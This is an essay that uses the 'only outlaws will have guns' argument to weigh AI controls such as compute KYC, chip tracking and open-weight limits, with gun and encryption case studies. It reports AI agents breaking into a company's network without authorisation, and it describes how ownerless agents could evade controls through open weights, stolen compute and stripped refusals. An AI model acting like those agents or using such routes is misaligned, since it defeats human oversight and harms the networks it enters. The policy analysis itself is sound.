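# Controls that burden law-abiding users more than rogue AI agents

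## The argument and how to test it

A law that restricts a dangerous tool affects everyone who uses it, and most of them mean no harm. Opponents argue that such laws burden honest users while determined offenders get the same thing another way. Americans have made this argument against gun control since at least the 1960s. Programmers and civil-liberties groups later made it against limits on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and against the copy protection that publishers put on music, films and games. In the 2020s, people began applying it to artificial intelligence, where the offender may be a program instead of a person.

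### Agents, weights and owners

A modern AI system is built around a *model*, a program that learned its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. What it learned is stored in its *weights*, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly each node in the model's network affects the next. To run the model, a person needs only a copy of the weights and enough *compute*, the processors (mainly graphics chips, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic.

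A model by itself turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an *AI agent* as a system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". To act this way, a model needs a second program, called a harness or scaffold, which gives it a goal and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, such as to run a command or open a web page, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished. Such an agent can write and run software, send email, spend money from an account its user opened, and hand parts of the job to other agents.

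Who can interfere with an agent depends on where its weights are. A *hosted model* stays on its provider's machines, so every request passes through the provider's software. The provider can log or refuse requests, close accounts, and fix a flaw for all users at once. *Open weights* are published for anyone to download. A person who downloads them can run the model at home or on a rented cloud machine, and the developer can't log or refuse their requests. Bengio and colleagues point out that such a person can also train away the model's built-in refusals, and that the developer can never recall the copies. In February 2026, they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models, whose weights stay private.

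A *rogue agent* is an AI system that takes consequential actions its developer and operator did not authorise. It need not have escaped its developer's hardware. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the network of the AI company Hugging Face without any human's approval. Yet their weights never left OpenAI's own hardware, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, and someone could have unplugged the machines as a last resort.

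An *ownerless agent* keeps itself running with no person or organisation controlling it or answerable for it. It would need a copy of a model's weights and machines to run them on. It would have to rent the machines with money it had earned or use them without their owner's permission (*stolen compute*). An agent that a criminal runs on hacked computers is not ownerless, because the police can in principle arrest the criminal and take control of the agent.

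Governments, researchers and companies have proposed or adopted five kinds of control that bear on such agents, and on people who would misuse the same models:

- *Customer identification*, also called know-your-customer or KYC, would oblige companies that rent out compute to verify who their customers are; *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* borrows the idea from banking and urges the US government to require it.
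- Chip tracking would let a manufacturer or a government check where an advanced AI processor has ended up after its sale.
- Restrictions on open weights would make developers test a model more rigorously before publishing it, or forbid them to publish the most capable ones.
- Usage restrictions make a hosted model refuse certain requests, such as help with breaking into computers, or reserve those abilities for approved users.
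- An *agent identifier* is a persistent credential that links an agent's actions to a responsible party or to the agent's own record, so that websites and banks can turn away agents that lack one.

### From a bumper sticker to an essay on AI

The best-known form of the argument is an American slogan. The entry *When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns*, on Barry Popik's website, traces it in print to December 1967, when a newspaper columnist in New York State reported that a reader had called to ask where to buy the bumper sticker. By July 1968, an advertisement in an Oregon newspaper listed it third among arguments against new federal gun legislation. Several early examples concern registration rather than a ban. A poster of February 1968 used the slogan against compulsory gun registration in New York, and San Francisco drivers had it on their cars that September, as a registration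 law took effect. Registration lets law-abiding owners keep their guns but requires paperwork, so the slogan describes the effect of a much harsher law than the one these users were fighting. Applied to AI, the argument has the same problem, because most of the proposed controls would let compliant actors (people and organisations that follow a rule once it exists, whether or not they posed any risk) keep the technology but require them to complete paperwork.

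Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, made the broadest version of this argument about AI after the Hugging Face intrusion, in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). He considers reserving models for select users, export controls on models and chips, blocking certain kinds of query, compulsory kill switches, and a pause in research, and concludes that they "are all futile". He writes that most of them apply in only one country, most do not affect models that people run on their own machines, and all of them ignore the pace of AI development worldwide.

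Between the sticker and the essay the wording changes a good deal, but the reasoning can be set out in one series of steps:

1. A control costs something to the people who obey it.
2. Nearly all of those people were harmless to begin with, so its costs fall mainly on people who posed no risk.
3. Offenders do not obey. They look for a *substitute route*, another way to the same thing.
4. A substitute route exists, and it serves them about as well as the one the control has closed.
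5. The control therefore prevents little harm.
6. A measure that costs harmless people a good deal and prevents little harm is not worth having.

When the argument is applied to AI, its defenders can add that fines, prison terms and lost licences don't threaten an agent with no owner. They can also add that such an agent needs nothing from companies that follow the rules if it runs openly released weights on stolen compute.

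The third premise supports the argument less than the slogan suggests. Offenders break rules, but a control often binds somebody else, such as the shop that sells the gun or the company that rents out the processors. Nobody can fine an ownerless agent, but a law-abiding cloud company can refuse to serve it. Breaking the rules then doesn't help the offender unless it can find another supplier. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, a factual claim that may be true for some controls and false for others.

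Schneier's three reasons all bear on that premise, since each describes a substitute route or how fast one improves. He also gives evidence of how good the substitutes are. By his account, the Czech company Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model in a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the results of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its skill at finding software flaws. The Chinese company Moonshot AI also released the weights of Kimi K3, which rivals its American competitors. For finding software flaws, the substitute looks close to the original, but this evidence falls far short of supporting "all". Nobody can copy a chip by downloading it, and the Aisle result has little bearing on whether a smuggler can find ten thousand chips.

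Schneier's claim is about national rules in a world without an international agreement, and an agreement that closed the foreign route would weaken it. He does not rule out the possibility of an effective control. In an earlier piece on Schneier on Security, *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, he wrote that any real solution needs collective action "that just isn't possible right now".

### Burden, futility and perversity

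The numbered argument contains two claims that people often treat as one, though either can be true without the other. The *burden claim* is that a control's burden falls mainly on compliant actors. The *futility claim* is that the control barely reduces harm because offenders switch to other routes.

The strongest evidence that such controls burden law-abiding users comes from June 2026. Anthropic released a model called Fable on 9 June. Three days later, according to Schneier on Security, the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic had no means of telling Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone, including the American customers the order did not target. Whether the order hindered any hostile users depends on what alternatives they had.

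The economist Albert Hirschman sorted arguments of this kind into three types in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of the standard objections to reform since the French Revolution. The *perversity* thesis is that a reform will worsen the condition it is meant to cure. The *futility* thesis is that it will "simply fail to 'make a dent'" (quoted in Memex 1.1, *Reactionary rhetoric*). The *jeopardy* thesis is that it endangers some earlier achievement. An essay on Hirschman in The New York Review of Books applies the first two to gun control. An opponent who predicts more violence is arguing perversity, and one who predicts no effect on the number of deaths is arguing futility.

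Hirschman (1988) remarked in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that previewed the book, that it is hard to argue both that a measure will backfire badly and that it will do nothing, and that different critics therefore usually make the two arguments. Schneier comes close to making both. He calls controls on AI futile, and he also says that they hurt defenders, because companies that block a model's hacking skills also block them for the people who investigate and repair break-ins. The two views can both be right if a control does not hinder attackers, which makes it futile, but weakens the people who resist them, which increases total harm.

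The burden claim is not one of Hirschman's three theses, but it resembles a fourth argument he mentions in passing. This more moderate objection accepts that a measure is feasible, and even desirable in isolation, but holds that its drawbacks are unacceptable. Hirschman thought it persuades fewer people than the perversity and futility theses because it requires comparing unlike things, which is difficult and subjective. When the measure sacrifices an older liberty, such as private correspondence, the objection overlaps with the jeopardy thesis.

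Hirschman had a low opinion of these objections, but his list does not refute anyone who uses one. He noted that progressives also use the perversity and futility arguments when they are out of power, and a stock argument can still be right in a given case. Some controls are futile, and finding out which ones requires the comparison that Hirschman called difficult.

### A test for any control

A short inequality expresses the comparison. Let *H* be the harm that would come through the route without the control. Let *s* be the share of that harm that moves to a substitute route once the control is in place, and *d* the substitute's effectiveness relative to the original, from 0 (useless) to 1 (just as good). Let *B* be the burden on compliant actors, and *D* any extra harm from hampering defenders.

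Of the original harm, the share 1 − *s* disappears, because those offenders give up or fail. The rest moves, and does *d* times as much damage as before. The harm that remains is *H·s·d*, so the control prevents *H* − *H·s·d*, or *H*(1 − *s·d*). The control is worthwhile if

*H*(1 − *s·d*) > *B* + *D*.

Offenders who get past the control itself, for example with a forged identity document, belong in *s* with a *d* of 1, or slightly less if the forgery takes them time and money.

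In an invented example, a rule requires 100,000 customers of cloud companies to prove their identity, at a cost of $200 each, so *B* is $20 million. Without the rule, $500 million of harm would pass through rented machines, and the rule does not hamper defenders. If 90% of the harmful activity moves elsewhere, to a substitute that works 80% as well, then *s·d* is 0.72. The rule prevents 28% of the $500 million, or $140 million, and passes easily. If 98% moves instead, to a substitute that works just as well, the rule prevents $10 million, half of what it costs, and fails.

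| Invented case | *s* | *d* | *D* | Harm prevented | *B* + *D* | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harm moves to a weaker substitute | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | $140 million | $20 million | Yes |
| All of it moves to a weaker substitute | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | $100 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Nearly all of it moves to an equal substitute | 0.98 | 1 | 0 | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| As in the top row, but the rule hampers defenders | 0.9 | 0.8 | $150 million | $140 million | $170 million | No |

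The control in the top row passes although 90% of the harmful activity moves elsewhere, because the harm it prevents is still seven times the burden it imposes. It would pass even if every offender moved, provided that the substitute remained only 80% as effective. With these figures for *H* and *B*, and no harm to defenders, the control breaks even when *s·d* equals 0.96. The objection that criminals will find another way is therefore weak until somebody shows how effective the other way is.

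The burden claim is also fully true in that top row. Essentially the whole $20 million falls on customers who would never have hurt anyone, yet the rule is still well worth its cost. The claim becomes an objection only when *B* is large relative to the harm prevented. If the identity check in the third row cost $50 a head instead of $200, the burden would fall to $5 million and the rule would pass, even though it looks futile.

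In the bottom row, the rule prevents $140 million of harm but causes $150 million by hampering defenders, so total harm rises by $10 million even without counting the customers' costs. This is perversity in Hirschman's sense, and it can happen even when the rule obstructs offenders.

Real cases do not come with such figures, and some of the quantities are easy to misread. The share *s* is a share of the harm, not of the people who would cause it. Bengio and colleagues expect that when hosting platforms delete a dangerous open-weight model, the obstacle will be significant for many casual users, but motivated ones can still get a copy elsewhere. If ninety-five would-be offenders in a hundred give up, but the other five would have done nearly all the damage, *s* is close to 1 and the control has achieved little. *B* is easy to underestimate, because adding up compliance costs leaves out people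 who lacked the required documents or who dropped a project because of the rule, and those people may have lost the most.

If open models catch up with closed ones within months, *d* for a restriction on hosted models starts below 1 and rises over time. The pace of development, which Schneier takes as a reason to call controls futile, is a better reason to call them temporary. A restriction that keeps an ability from attackers for six months prevents six months of harm, and if defenders use that time to repair their software, part of the benefit lasts. Whether the benefit outweighs the burden depends on the size of each and on whether the restriction also shuts out defenders.

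Finally, *s* and *d* depend on which other routes are open. If agents can either rent machines or steal them, a rule on renting and an effort against theft may each fail the test alone, because agents can switch to the other route, but the two together might pass. Assessing controls one at a time can thus make each look futile when the pair is not. Assessing risks one at a time can similarly lead to too much being allowed. The release of an open-weight model is usually judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

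### When a threshold decides

In the inequality, harm is proportional to the offender's means, so an offender with 80% of the means does 80% of the damage. That is a fair approximation for fraud or burglary, where there are many offences and each does limited harm. It fails for a catastrophe that happens only when somebody passes a threshold.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent needs 10,000 GPUs at once to do something catastrophic, and that it could rent 20,000. A strict identity check closes that route, so the agent turns to theft. If it can steal 12,000, then *d* is 0.6, and the formula implies that the check prevents 40% of the harm. But the check prevents none of it, because 12,000 GPUs are enough. If the agent can steal only 8,000, then *d* is 0.4, and the formula implies that the check prevents 60% of the harm, when it actually prevents the whole catastrophe. In such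 a case, the check's effect depends on whether the agent can reach the threshold by the substitute route alone.

The share *s* is also much less informative here, because one success is enough. If there are a hundred rogue agents, each with an independent 5% chance of finding a substitute route that reaches the threshold, the average share that moves is only 5%, and the control would rate as excellent under the ordinary formula. But the chance that at least one agent succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If only two or three such agents existed, the chance would be about 10% or 14%, and a control that stopped most of them would be very useful.

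An agent can still reach some thresholds by the worse route, but more slowly. If it gathers stolen machines one by one, it may eventually reach 10,000, as long as it gains them faster than their owners discover it and clean them up. A control that leaves the agent only this route delays it, and the value of the delay depends on how quickly anyone notices.

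## Firearms: background checks and the underground market

The slogan about outlaws began as a prediction about guns, and researchers have since collected several decades of American evidence on it. *Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) sets out the federal rules. Since 1968, anyone in the business of selling guns has needed a licence, and since 1994 licensed dealers have had to check that the buyer may legally own a gun. A felony conviction, for example, disqualifies a buyer. Private owners who sell a gun need no licence and, under federal law, do not have to run a check, but they must not knowingly sell to someone who is barred from owning one. Some states also require checks on private sales (a "universal" or "comprehensive" background check) or require buyers to get a permit first.

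Gun-rights groups argue that background checks screen the wrong people. NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, wrote in *Study* (2015) that "criminals do not use legal markets to obtain guns." *Wouldn’t It Be A Good Idea To Ask The Criminals* (2015), published in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, used the same research to argue against universal checks. The reasoning is that offenders get guns from people they know, who will ignore a requirement to run checks, so the requirement burdens only the private sellers who obey it. In *Inmate Survey*, an article for the gun industry's trade association, Keane (2019) added that the share of criminals' guns that come from retailers has dropped by ten percentage points over time.

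### Where offenders get their guns

Keane was writing about a 2016 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, reported in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019). Interviewers questioned 24,848 prisoners in 364 state and federal prisons, and the bureau weighted the answers to represent prisoners nationally. About 21% had a gun with them during their offence. Of those who said where it came from, 43% named the street or the underground market, 25% a friend, relative or other individual, and 6% theft. Only 10% had bought or traded for it at a retail source, such as a gun shop, pawn shop or gun show. Most of the rest had found the gun at the scene or had an accomplice who brought it.

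Interviews in Chicago gave an even lower figure. In autumn 2013, Philip Cook, Susan Parker and Harold Pollack interviewed 99 inmates of the Cook County Jail, promising them anonymity. The sheriff had selected the inmates for their involvement with guns and gangs, so they represent committed offenders better than everyone who commits a crime with a gun. *Observations on Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, 2015) reports that 3% of their guns came directly from gun stores, compared with 60% for the American public. *Results of the Chicago Inmate Survey of Gun Access and Use* (Cook, Pollack and White, 2018) describes a larger survey from 2016. Its 221 respondents, all men in Illinois prisons, had been arrested in Chicago an average of 16 times. Fewer than 1% reported buying a gun from a store, and 7% reported stealing one. *Key Findings* (Cook, Pollack and White, 2019), a summary of the survey, reports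 that friends supplied 30% of the guns and acquaintances 13%.

The advocates are therefore right about where armed offenders get their guns. But this does not show that the checks are useless, because all these offenders were already subject to them. Cook and colleagues point out that very few of the 221 men could have qualified for the licence that Illinois requires of gun owners. Without that obstacle, some of them would presumably have bought from shops, as most of the public does. Checks that drove offenders out of the shops would also produce the fall in the retail share that Keane reports. And a count of where armed offenders got their guns leaves out anyone who wanted a gun and never found one.

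The retail share, 10% on average nationally, also varies widely by crime. Alper and Glaze report that 37% of prisoners serving time for homicide had used a gun in the offence and 5.2% had used one from a retail source, so about one in seven of the guns used in these homicides were retail guns. For robbery the figures are 31.5% and 1.3%, or about one in 24. Some killers owned their guns lawfully until the crime, and a check of past records can't identify them. Most of the prisoners who had bought from a licensed dealer said that the dealer had run a check.

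### How good the underground market is

A common view holds that people can easily avoid background checks by buying guns on the underground market. Cook, Ludwig and colleagues quote a Chicago gang member who compared buying a gun on the street to using a fast-food drive-through. To find out whether this was typical, their co-author Sudhir Venkatesh interviewed several hundred people in a poor, high-crime area of the city's South Side, including young people in and out of gangs, thieves, prostitutes, gun suppliers and the brokers who connect suppliers with customers.

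Young gun owners outside the gangs had paid between $250 and $400, and brokers mostly sold guns for $150 to $350. The guns were typically low-quality pistols of makes that sold for $50 to $100 on legal websites. A broker charged $30 to $50 per transaction, and brokers reported that 30% to 40% of attempted deals fell through. Sometimes the supplier had no gun, the two sides could not agree on a place to meet, or the broker suspected the customer was an undercover police officer. Of 17 people who made much of their living from theft, only one claimed to be able to find a gun in less than a week.

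Ammunition was even scarcer. Waits of one to four weeks were not unusual, and one young man had paid $50 for ten bullets, when $50 bought 500 in a shop. Some thieves left their guns unloaded on minor jobs to save bullets for bigger ones. Buyers often knew little about the guns they were getting. Fewer than one in ten of the young people outside gangs had ever learned from anyone how to use a gun, and sellers discouraged test firing. This mattered less to the many who wanted a gun to show to other people, since a broken one served just as well.

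The paper's explanation is that the market is both illegal and thin, meaning that it has few buyers and sellers. The paper estimates that the area, with about 48,000 residents, saw at most 1,400 gun sales a year, compared with at least 200,000 cocaine sales. A thin market can work well if it is legal, as it does for collectors of antique dolls, who can find each other on eBay. Drug markets are illegal but can work well because they are busy, so buyers learn which corners to visit and sellers have a reputation to protect. Drug gangs could easily have supplied guns, but their leaders mostly stayed out because the police reacted much more harshly to guns than to drugs, and a gun sale could put the more profitable drug trade at risk.

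This is good evidence of friction, but the researchers attributed it mainly to policing and to Chicago's relatively low rate of gun ownership, rather than to the city's handgun ban. The ban had covered most handguns since 1982, and they found that it had not reduced gun ownership in the city. The interviewees were also a convenience sample from a single area, and the price comparison is rough because Venkatesh did not record the condition of the guns.

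The prisoners interviewed in 2016 seem to have had an easier time. Cook and colleagues report a median price of only $200, although the men described more than half of their guns as new or like new. Only 15% of those who had been looking for a gun said it took more than a month. But the two studies reached different people. The prisoners were among the most criminally active men in Chicago and mostly dealt with people they knew, whereas many of Venkatesh's interviewees were 18- to 21-year-olds with no gang connections. *Transactions Costs in the Underground Gun Market* describes the general pattern, in which well-connected criminals get guns easily while others find it difficult and expensive. In the inequality, *d* varies among offenders and is highest for those whom surveys of hardened offenders are most likely to reach.

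### How lawful guns reach offenders

A rule on gun shops can also affect people who never enter one. *Whose guns are stolen?* explains that virtually every gun in the United States starts out legal, sold by a licensed dealer to someone who passes a check. Some guns then move from lawful to unlawful hands, which is called *diversion*. An eligible person may buy a gun for someone who could not pass a check (a *straw purchase*), an owner may give a gun away or sell it without a check, or a thief may take it. Guns often change hands several times. Half of the guns that police recovered from Chicago gang members were more than 11.6 years old, and only a tenth were less than two, according to Cook.

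A dealer who turns away a straw purchaser therefore keeps a gun out of a chain of sales that might end with a robber years later. The robber then finds fewer guns for sale or pays more for one. If diversion works this way, offenders should carry guns more often where lawful owners have more of them. *Transactions Costs in the Underground Gun Market* reports that the share of robberies and other violent crimes involving a gun closely follows the local rate of legal ownership. This correlation could have other causes, such as more robbers being lawful owners themselves, but it is hard to reconcile with the legal and underground markets being separate.

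Diversion also limits what a check can do. When Cook, Ludwig and colleagues wrote, Americans owned between 200 and 250 million guns, enough to supply offenders for many years even if every new sale were legal. Theft also bypasses checks. *Gun theft from private citizens in the US 2020–2024* estimates that about 200,000 gun owners had a gun stolen each year in that period. Few offenders steal their guns themselves, according to the surveys, but many buy guns that someone else stole. Straw purchases at nearby shops seem to have mattered less on the South Side. If wives and girlfriends were often buying guns for men who couldn't, one would expect many of the guns confiscated there to have been bought recently and locally by women. Only about 2% had been bought by a woman in the surrounding county within the previous three years.

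It is hard to tell how much each channel contributes nationally. Since the early 2000s, Congress has restricted the sharing of federal records that trace a gun to its first sale. Laqueur, McCort and colleagues (2023) write in *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* that these restrictions have ruled out detailed research using the records, except at the local level.

### Effects on deaths

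Interviews can show that offenders have trouble getting guns, but they can't show whether this reduces deaths. Researchers study that by comparing places with and without a law, and the best-known comparisons have produced conflicting results.

Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook (2000) evaluated the Brady Act, which introduced the federal checks in 1994. They compared the 32 states where the Act brought in new checks with the states that already had similar ones, and found no detectable difference in how homicide rates changed, though gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over. Alvaro Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues (2019) studied California, which in 1991 extended checks to nearly all private sales and barred people convicted of certain violent misdemeanours from having guns. They compared California with a weighted mixture of other states whose combined death rates had matched its own before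 the law, and found no net effect on gun homicides in the following decade.

Both results support the futility claim less than they appear to. The Brady Act left private sales alone, so an offender whom a dealer refused could still buy a gun, though illegally, from a private owner who asked no questions. The Act may also have reduced homicides in the comparison states, if fewer guns reached them from states whose dealers had previously run no checks. The difference between the two groups would then understate the Act's effect. In California, private sellers may have ignored the new requirement.

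Studies of permit laws point the other way. Connecticut began requiring a permit for handgun purchases in 1995, and researchers found fewer gun homicides afterwards than in a synthetic comparison built from other states. They also found that gun homicides rose in Missouri after it repealed a similar requirement in 2007. The opposite results of adopting and repealing a permit law make coincidence a less likely explanation, but they come from only two states. Missouri also widened its self-defence law in the year it dropped the permit, and Connecticut's result depends on which states are used for comparison. Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, describe how difficult it is to isolate the effect of one gun law from that of others. The usual remedies have problems too. For instance, adding up a state's laws into a single score treats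 them as interchangeable.

A permit might plausibly succeed where a check alone does not, because the buyer must apply for it before buying a gun. Villarreal, Barnhorst and colleagues, who favour permit laws, argue in *Firearm Purchaser Licensing* that this makes buyers and sellers more accountable. A private seller need only ask to see the permit, and one who sells without it can't claim ignorance as easily. Researchers who had found no effect from comprehensive checks suggested the lack of a permit requirement as a possible explanation. NRA-ILA (2018) objected that this was a way of asking for more gun control whatever the result. It also pointed out that the research organisation RAND, which had reviewed the earlier permit studies, considered their evidence on homicide uncertain.

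RAND has since become more confident. The fifth edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first, and RAND (2026) reports increased confidence that permit laws may reduce both gun homicides and homicides overall. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, lists the ratings, of which "supportive" is the highest, followed by "moderate" and "limited":

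| Law | Apparent effect | RAND's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checks by licensed dealers | Fewer gun homicides | Moderate |
| Checks on private sales | Fewer homicides overall | Moderate |
| Permit to purchase | Fewer gun homicides and fewer homicides overall | Limited |
| Waiting periods | Fewer gun suicides and fewer homicides overall | Moderate |
| Gun bans for people under domestic-violence restraining orders | Fewer killings of intimate partners, by gun and overall | Moderate |

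The ratings describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so "limited" for permits does not mean that permits do less than checks. The entries for overall homicides are the most useful here because they include killings by offenders who couldn't get a gun and used another weapon, such as a knife. If the substitute were as deadly, gun homicides would fall but the total would stay the same.

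The Second Amendment Foundation's *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report* attacks the review because Arnold Ventures, a billionaire couple's philanthropy, helped fund it. RAND discloses this support. A reader who distrusts the funding has reason to check the underlying studies, most of which RAND did not write, but the funding doesn't show that private-sale checks have no effect.

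### Guns assembled at home

In the 2010s, people who could not pass a background check gained a new way to get a gun. Companies sold kits containing an unfinished frame that a buyer could complete with ordinary tools. Federal law treats the frame as the gun itself, but the sellers regarded the kits as parts, so they ran no checks and stamped no serial numbers. The finished weapons became known as "ghost guns" because police could not trace them.

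For someone without contacts, this could be a better route than the one Venkatesh studied. Ordering a parcel involves no broker, no meeting with an armed stranger and no risk that the seller is an undercover officer. But it still depended on a company that had an address and could lose its business. In 2022, the federal firearms agency issued a rule that treats many such kits as firearms, requiring the same licences, serial numbers and background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025, by seven votes to two. Because the case challenged the rule as a whole, the decision leaves room for disputes over particular products.

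The rule can't stop a person from making the frame from scratch, for instance on a 3D printer. That takes equipment, some skill and patience, and the maker still has to find ammunition. For a determined hobbyist, this may be nearly as good as buying from a shop, but a teenager who wants a gun within days could get one more easily from a friend.

### What lawful buyers pay

The claim that controls burden law-abiding users more is largely correct for guns. If 60% of the public's guns come from stores and between 3% and 10% of offenders' guns do, the buyers whom dealers check are overwhelmingly harmless. Some rules have burdened these buyers more than others. The Brady Act made handgun buyers wait five days until 1998, when a permanent system of federal checks replaced the wait, according to The Journalist's Resource. Illinois requires a licence to own a gun or even ammunition, and when Cook,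 Ludwig and colleagues studied Chicago, the city had almost no legal gun shops, so lawful buyers had to travel outside it to buy any firearm.

Few researchers have measured these burdens. Napoletano notes major gaps in the evidence on defensive gun use, hunting and recreation, where many owners would say the losses fall. The average delay is also a poor measure of the burden, because the same week's wait that annoys a collector could endanger a woman whose former husband has threatened to kill her.

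Still, a rough calculation shows how large the burden would need to be to outweigh the benefit. Cook, Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that gun violence costs American society about $100 billion a year. A rule that prevented 1% of that would be worth $1 billion. If it applied to 20 million purchases a year (an invented round number), the benefit would exceed the burden as long as each purchase cost the buyer less than $50 in fees, time and lost opportunities. Checks that take minutes would probably fall below that limit, whereas a permit that takes weeks and several office visits would have to prevent considerably more violence to be worthwhile.

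Some lawful buyers also benefit. More than half of American gun deaths are suicides, and a waiting period may outlast a crisis in which a buyer would have shot himself. The argument's division of people into offenders and the harmless leaves out such buyers.

### Values for *s* and *d*

No study measures *s* or *d* directly, but the effect of a law on deaths gives an indication of their product. Suppose that, without the law, a share *q* of gun homicides would involve guns from the route it controls, and that the law reduces all gun homicides by a share *r*. The reduction within the route is *r*/*q*, so

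*s·d* = 1 − *r*/*q*.

If half of all gun homicides would have involved guns from the controlled route and the law cut the total by 10%, *s·d* would be 0.8. If the law cut the total by only 2%, which a comparison of states could easily miss, *s·d* would be 0.96. A law found to have "no detectable effect" could therefore still prevent one in 25 of the deaths it could have influenced, which may be enough to justify a cheap check.

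The interviews suggest that *s* is high, since people determined to have a gun mostly keep looking, and offenders with many contacts lose little by avoiding shops. For those offenders, *d* is also close to 1. It is lower for young people without connections, who face higher prices, failed deals and weeks of searching, and lower still for those who end up with a knife. RAND's ratings for total homicides imply that *s·d* is below 1 for checks on private sales, but how far below is unclear because results from individual states conflict. Most of the reduction probably comes from people with little access to the underground market, since the law would hardly affect a gang member whose group keeps a stash of fifteen guns.

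## Encryption: export limits, mandated access and criminal phone networks

In June 1991, a free program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, began to spread across computer networks, letting anyone with a home computer encrypt email. Its manual, Phil Zimmermann's *PGP User's Guide* (1991), adapts the slogan of the gun debate: "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." Zimmermann, an American programmer, was alarmed by a Senate proposal that makers of communications equipment should ensure the government could read encrypted messages when authorised by law. He argued that intelligence agencies, big drug traffickers and large companies already had good encryption, while most ordinary people did not. He wanted everyone to encrypt even routine mail, just as everyone uses envelopes, so that encrypting it would not look suspicious.

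PGP gives each user a public key, which anyone may know, and a matching secret key. To send a message, the program generates a random *session key*, encrypts the message with it, and then encrypts the session key with the recipient's public key. Only the recipient's secret key can decrypt the session key. Much of the later dispute was about whether anyone besides the recipient should be able to obtain the session key.

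### Export licences

Americans could legally use encryption of any strength at home, but the US government classed it as a munition, as Blaze (2011) explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. Anyone who exported it therefore needed a State Department licence, even to offer a free program for download. Zimmermann came under criminal investigation after PGP spread abroad, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

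Exporters could get permission much more easily if their products used short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and a fast enough computer can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 56-bit keys of the American standard at the time took 65,536 times as long to search. The export limits also left law-abiding Americans less secure, because a company that wanted to sell one product worldwide had a reason to give its American customers weak encryption too. Blaze recalls that the threat of prosecution discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products at all.

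The Clinton administration abandoned most of these controls at the end of 1999. *Keys under doormats*, by fifteen computer scientists and security specialists (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), attributes the change to pressure from industry, looser rules in the European Union, defeats in American courts and the growth of online commerce.

### How key escrow worked

In April 1993, the government had offered manufacturers a compromise, the Clipper chip. They could export its strong encryption, provided that the police could get a spare key. According to Blaze, who worked at AT&T's research laboratory, the company had announced a telephone scrambler in 1992, and officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. He says officials persuaded AT&T to put Clipper in it instead and promised to buy a large number of the scramblers at more than $1,000 each.

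*Key escrow* means depositing a key with a third party who may release it only under set conditions. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how Clipper's version was meant to work:

1. The factory gives each chip a permanent *unit key* and splits a copy into two parts. An office in the Commerce Department holds one part, and an office in the Treasury holds the other.
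2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agree on a session key. The chip sends an extra block of data with the call, containing its serial number and the session key, which it has encrypted with its unit key.
3. Police with a court order for a wiretap intercept the call. They open the block with a *family key* common to all the chips and read the serial number.
4. They show the serial number and the court's authorisation to the two offices, and each releases its part of the unit key.
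5. The police combine the parts, use the unit key to recover the session key, and decrypt the call.

The two offices can release only the chip's own key. If a user encrypts a file with PGP and then sends it through an escrowed device, police who complete all five steps get a PGP-encrypted file that they still can't read. Draft export rules from 1995 would have barred approved products from encrypting the same data several times, but a user could still have run two products one after the other.

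Blaze found another way around the system in 1994. The receiving chip checked the extra block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed. The chip would accept that block, but the police would find no usable session key in it, so an offender could have used the government's strong cipher without giving the government access.

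The government made Clipper voluntary. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), the notice in which the US standards agency NIST adopted the system, estimates that the escrow offices would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Nearly all the companies and individuals who commented opposed it. Twenty-one of them objected that criminals were unlikely to use the system, and NIST replied only that the administration wanted to make strong encryption widely available and affordable through escrow devices.

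A voluntary system imposed little on the public, but offenders could decline to use it. Many critics suspected that it would become compulsory. In *Why I Wrote PGP*, Zimmermann recalls that FBI director Louis Freeh said in 1994 that he would have to seek legislation if Clipper failed and other encryption blocked FBI wiretaps. Congress never passed such a law, and by 2000 the government had given up on key escrow.

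### Products outside American law

When American and British officials revived the idea in the 2010s, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) counted the alternatives. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* lists 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States, 112 of them from Germany. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source, so anyone could read and copy the open-source code. A similar survey in 1999, when the export controls were still in force, had found 805 products in 35 countries outside the United States.

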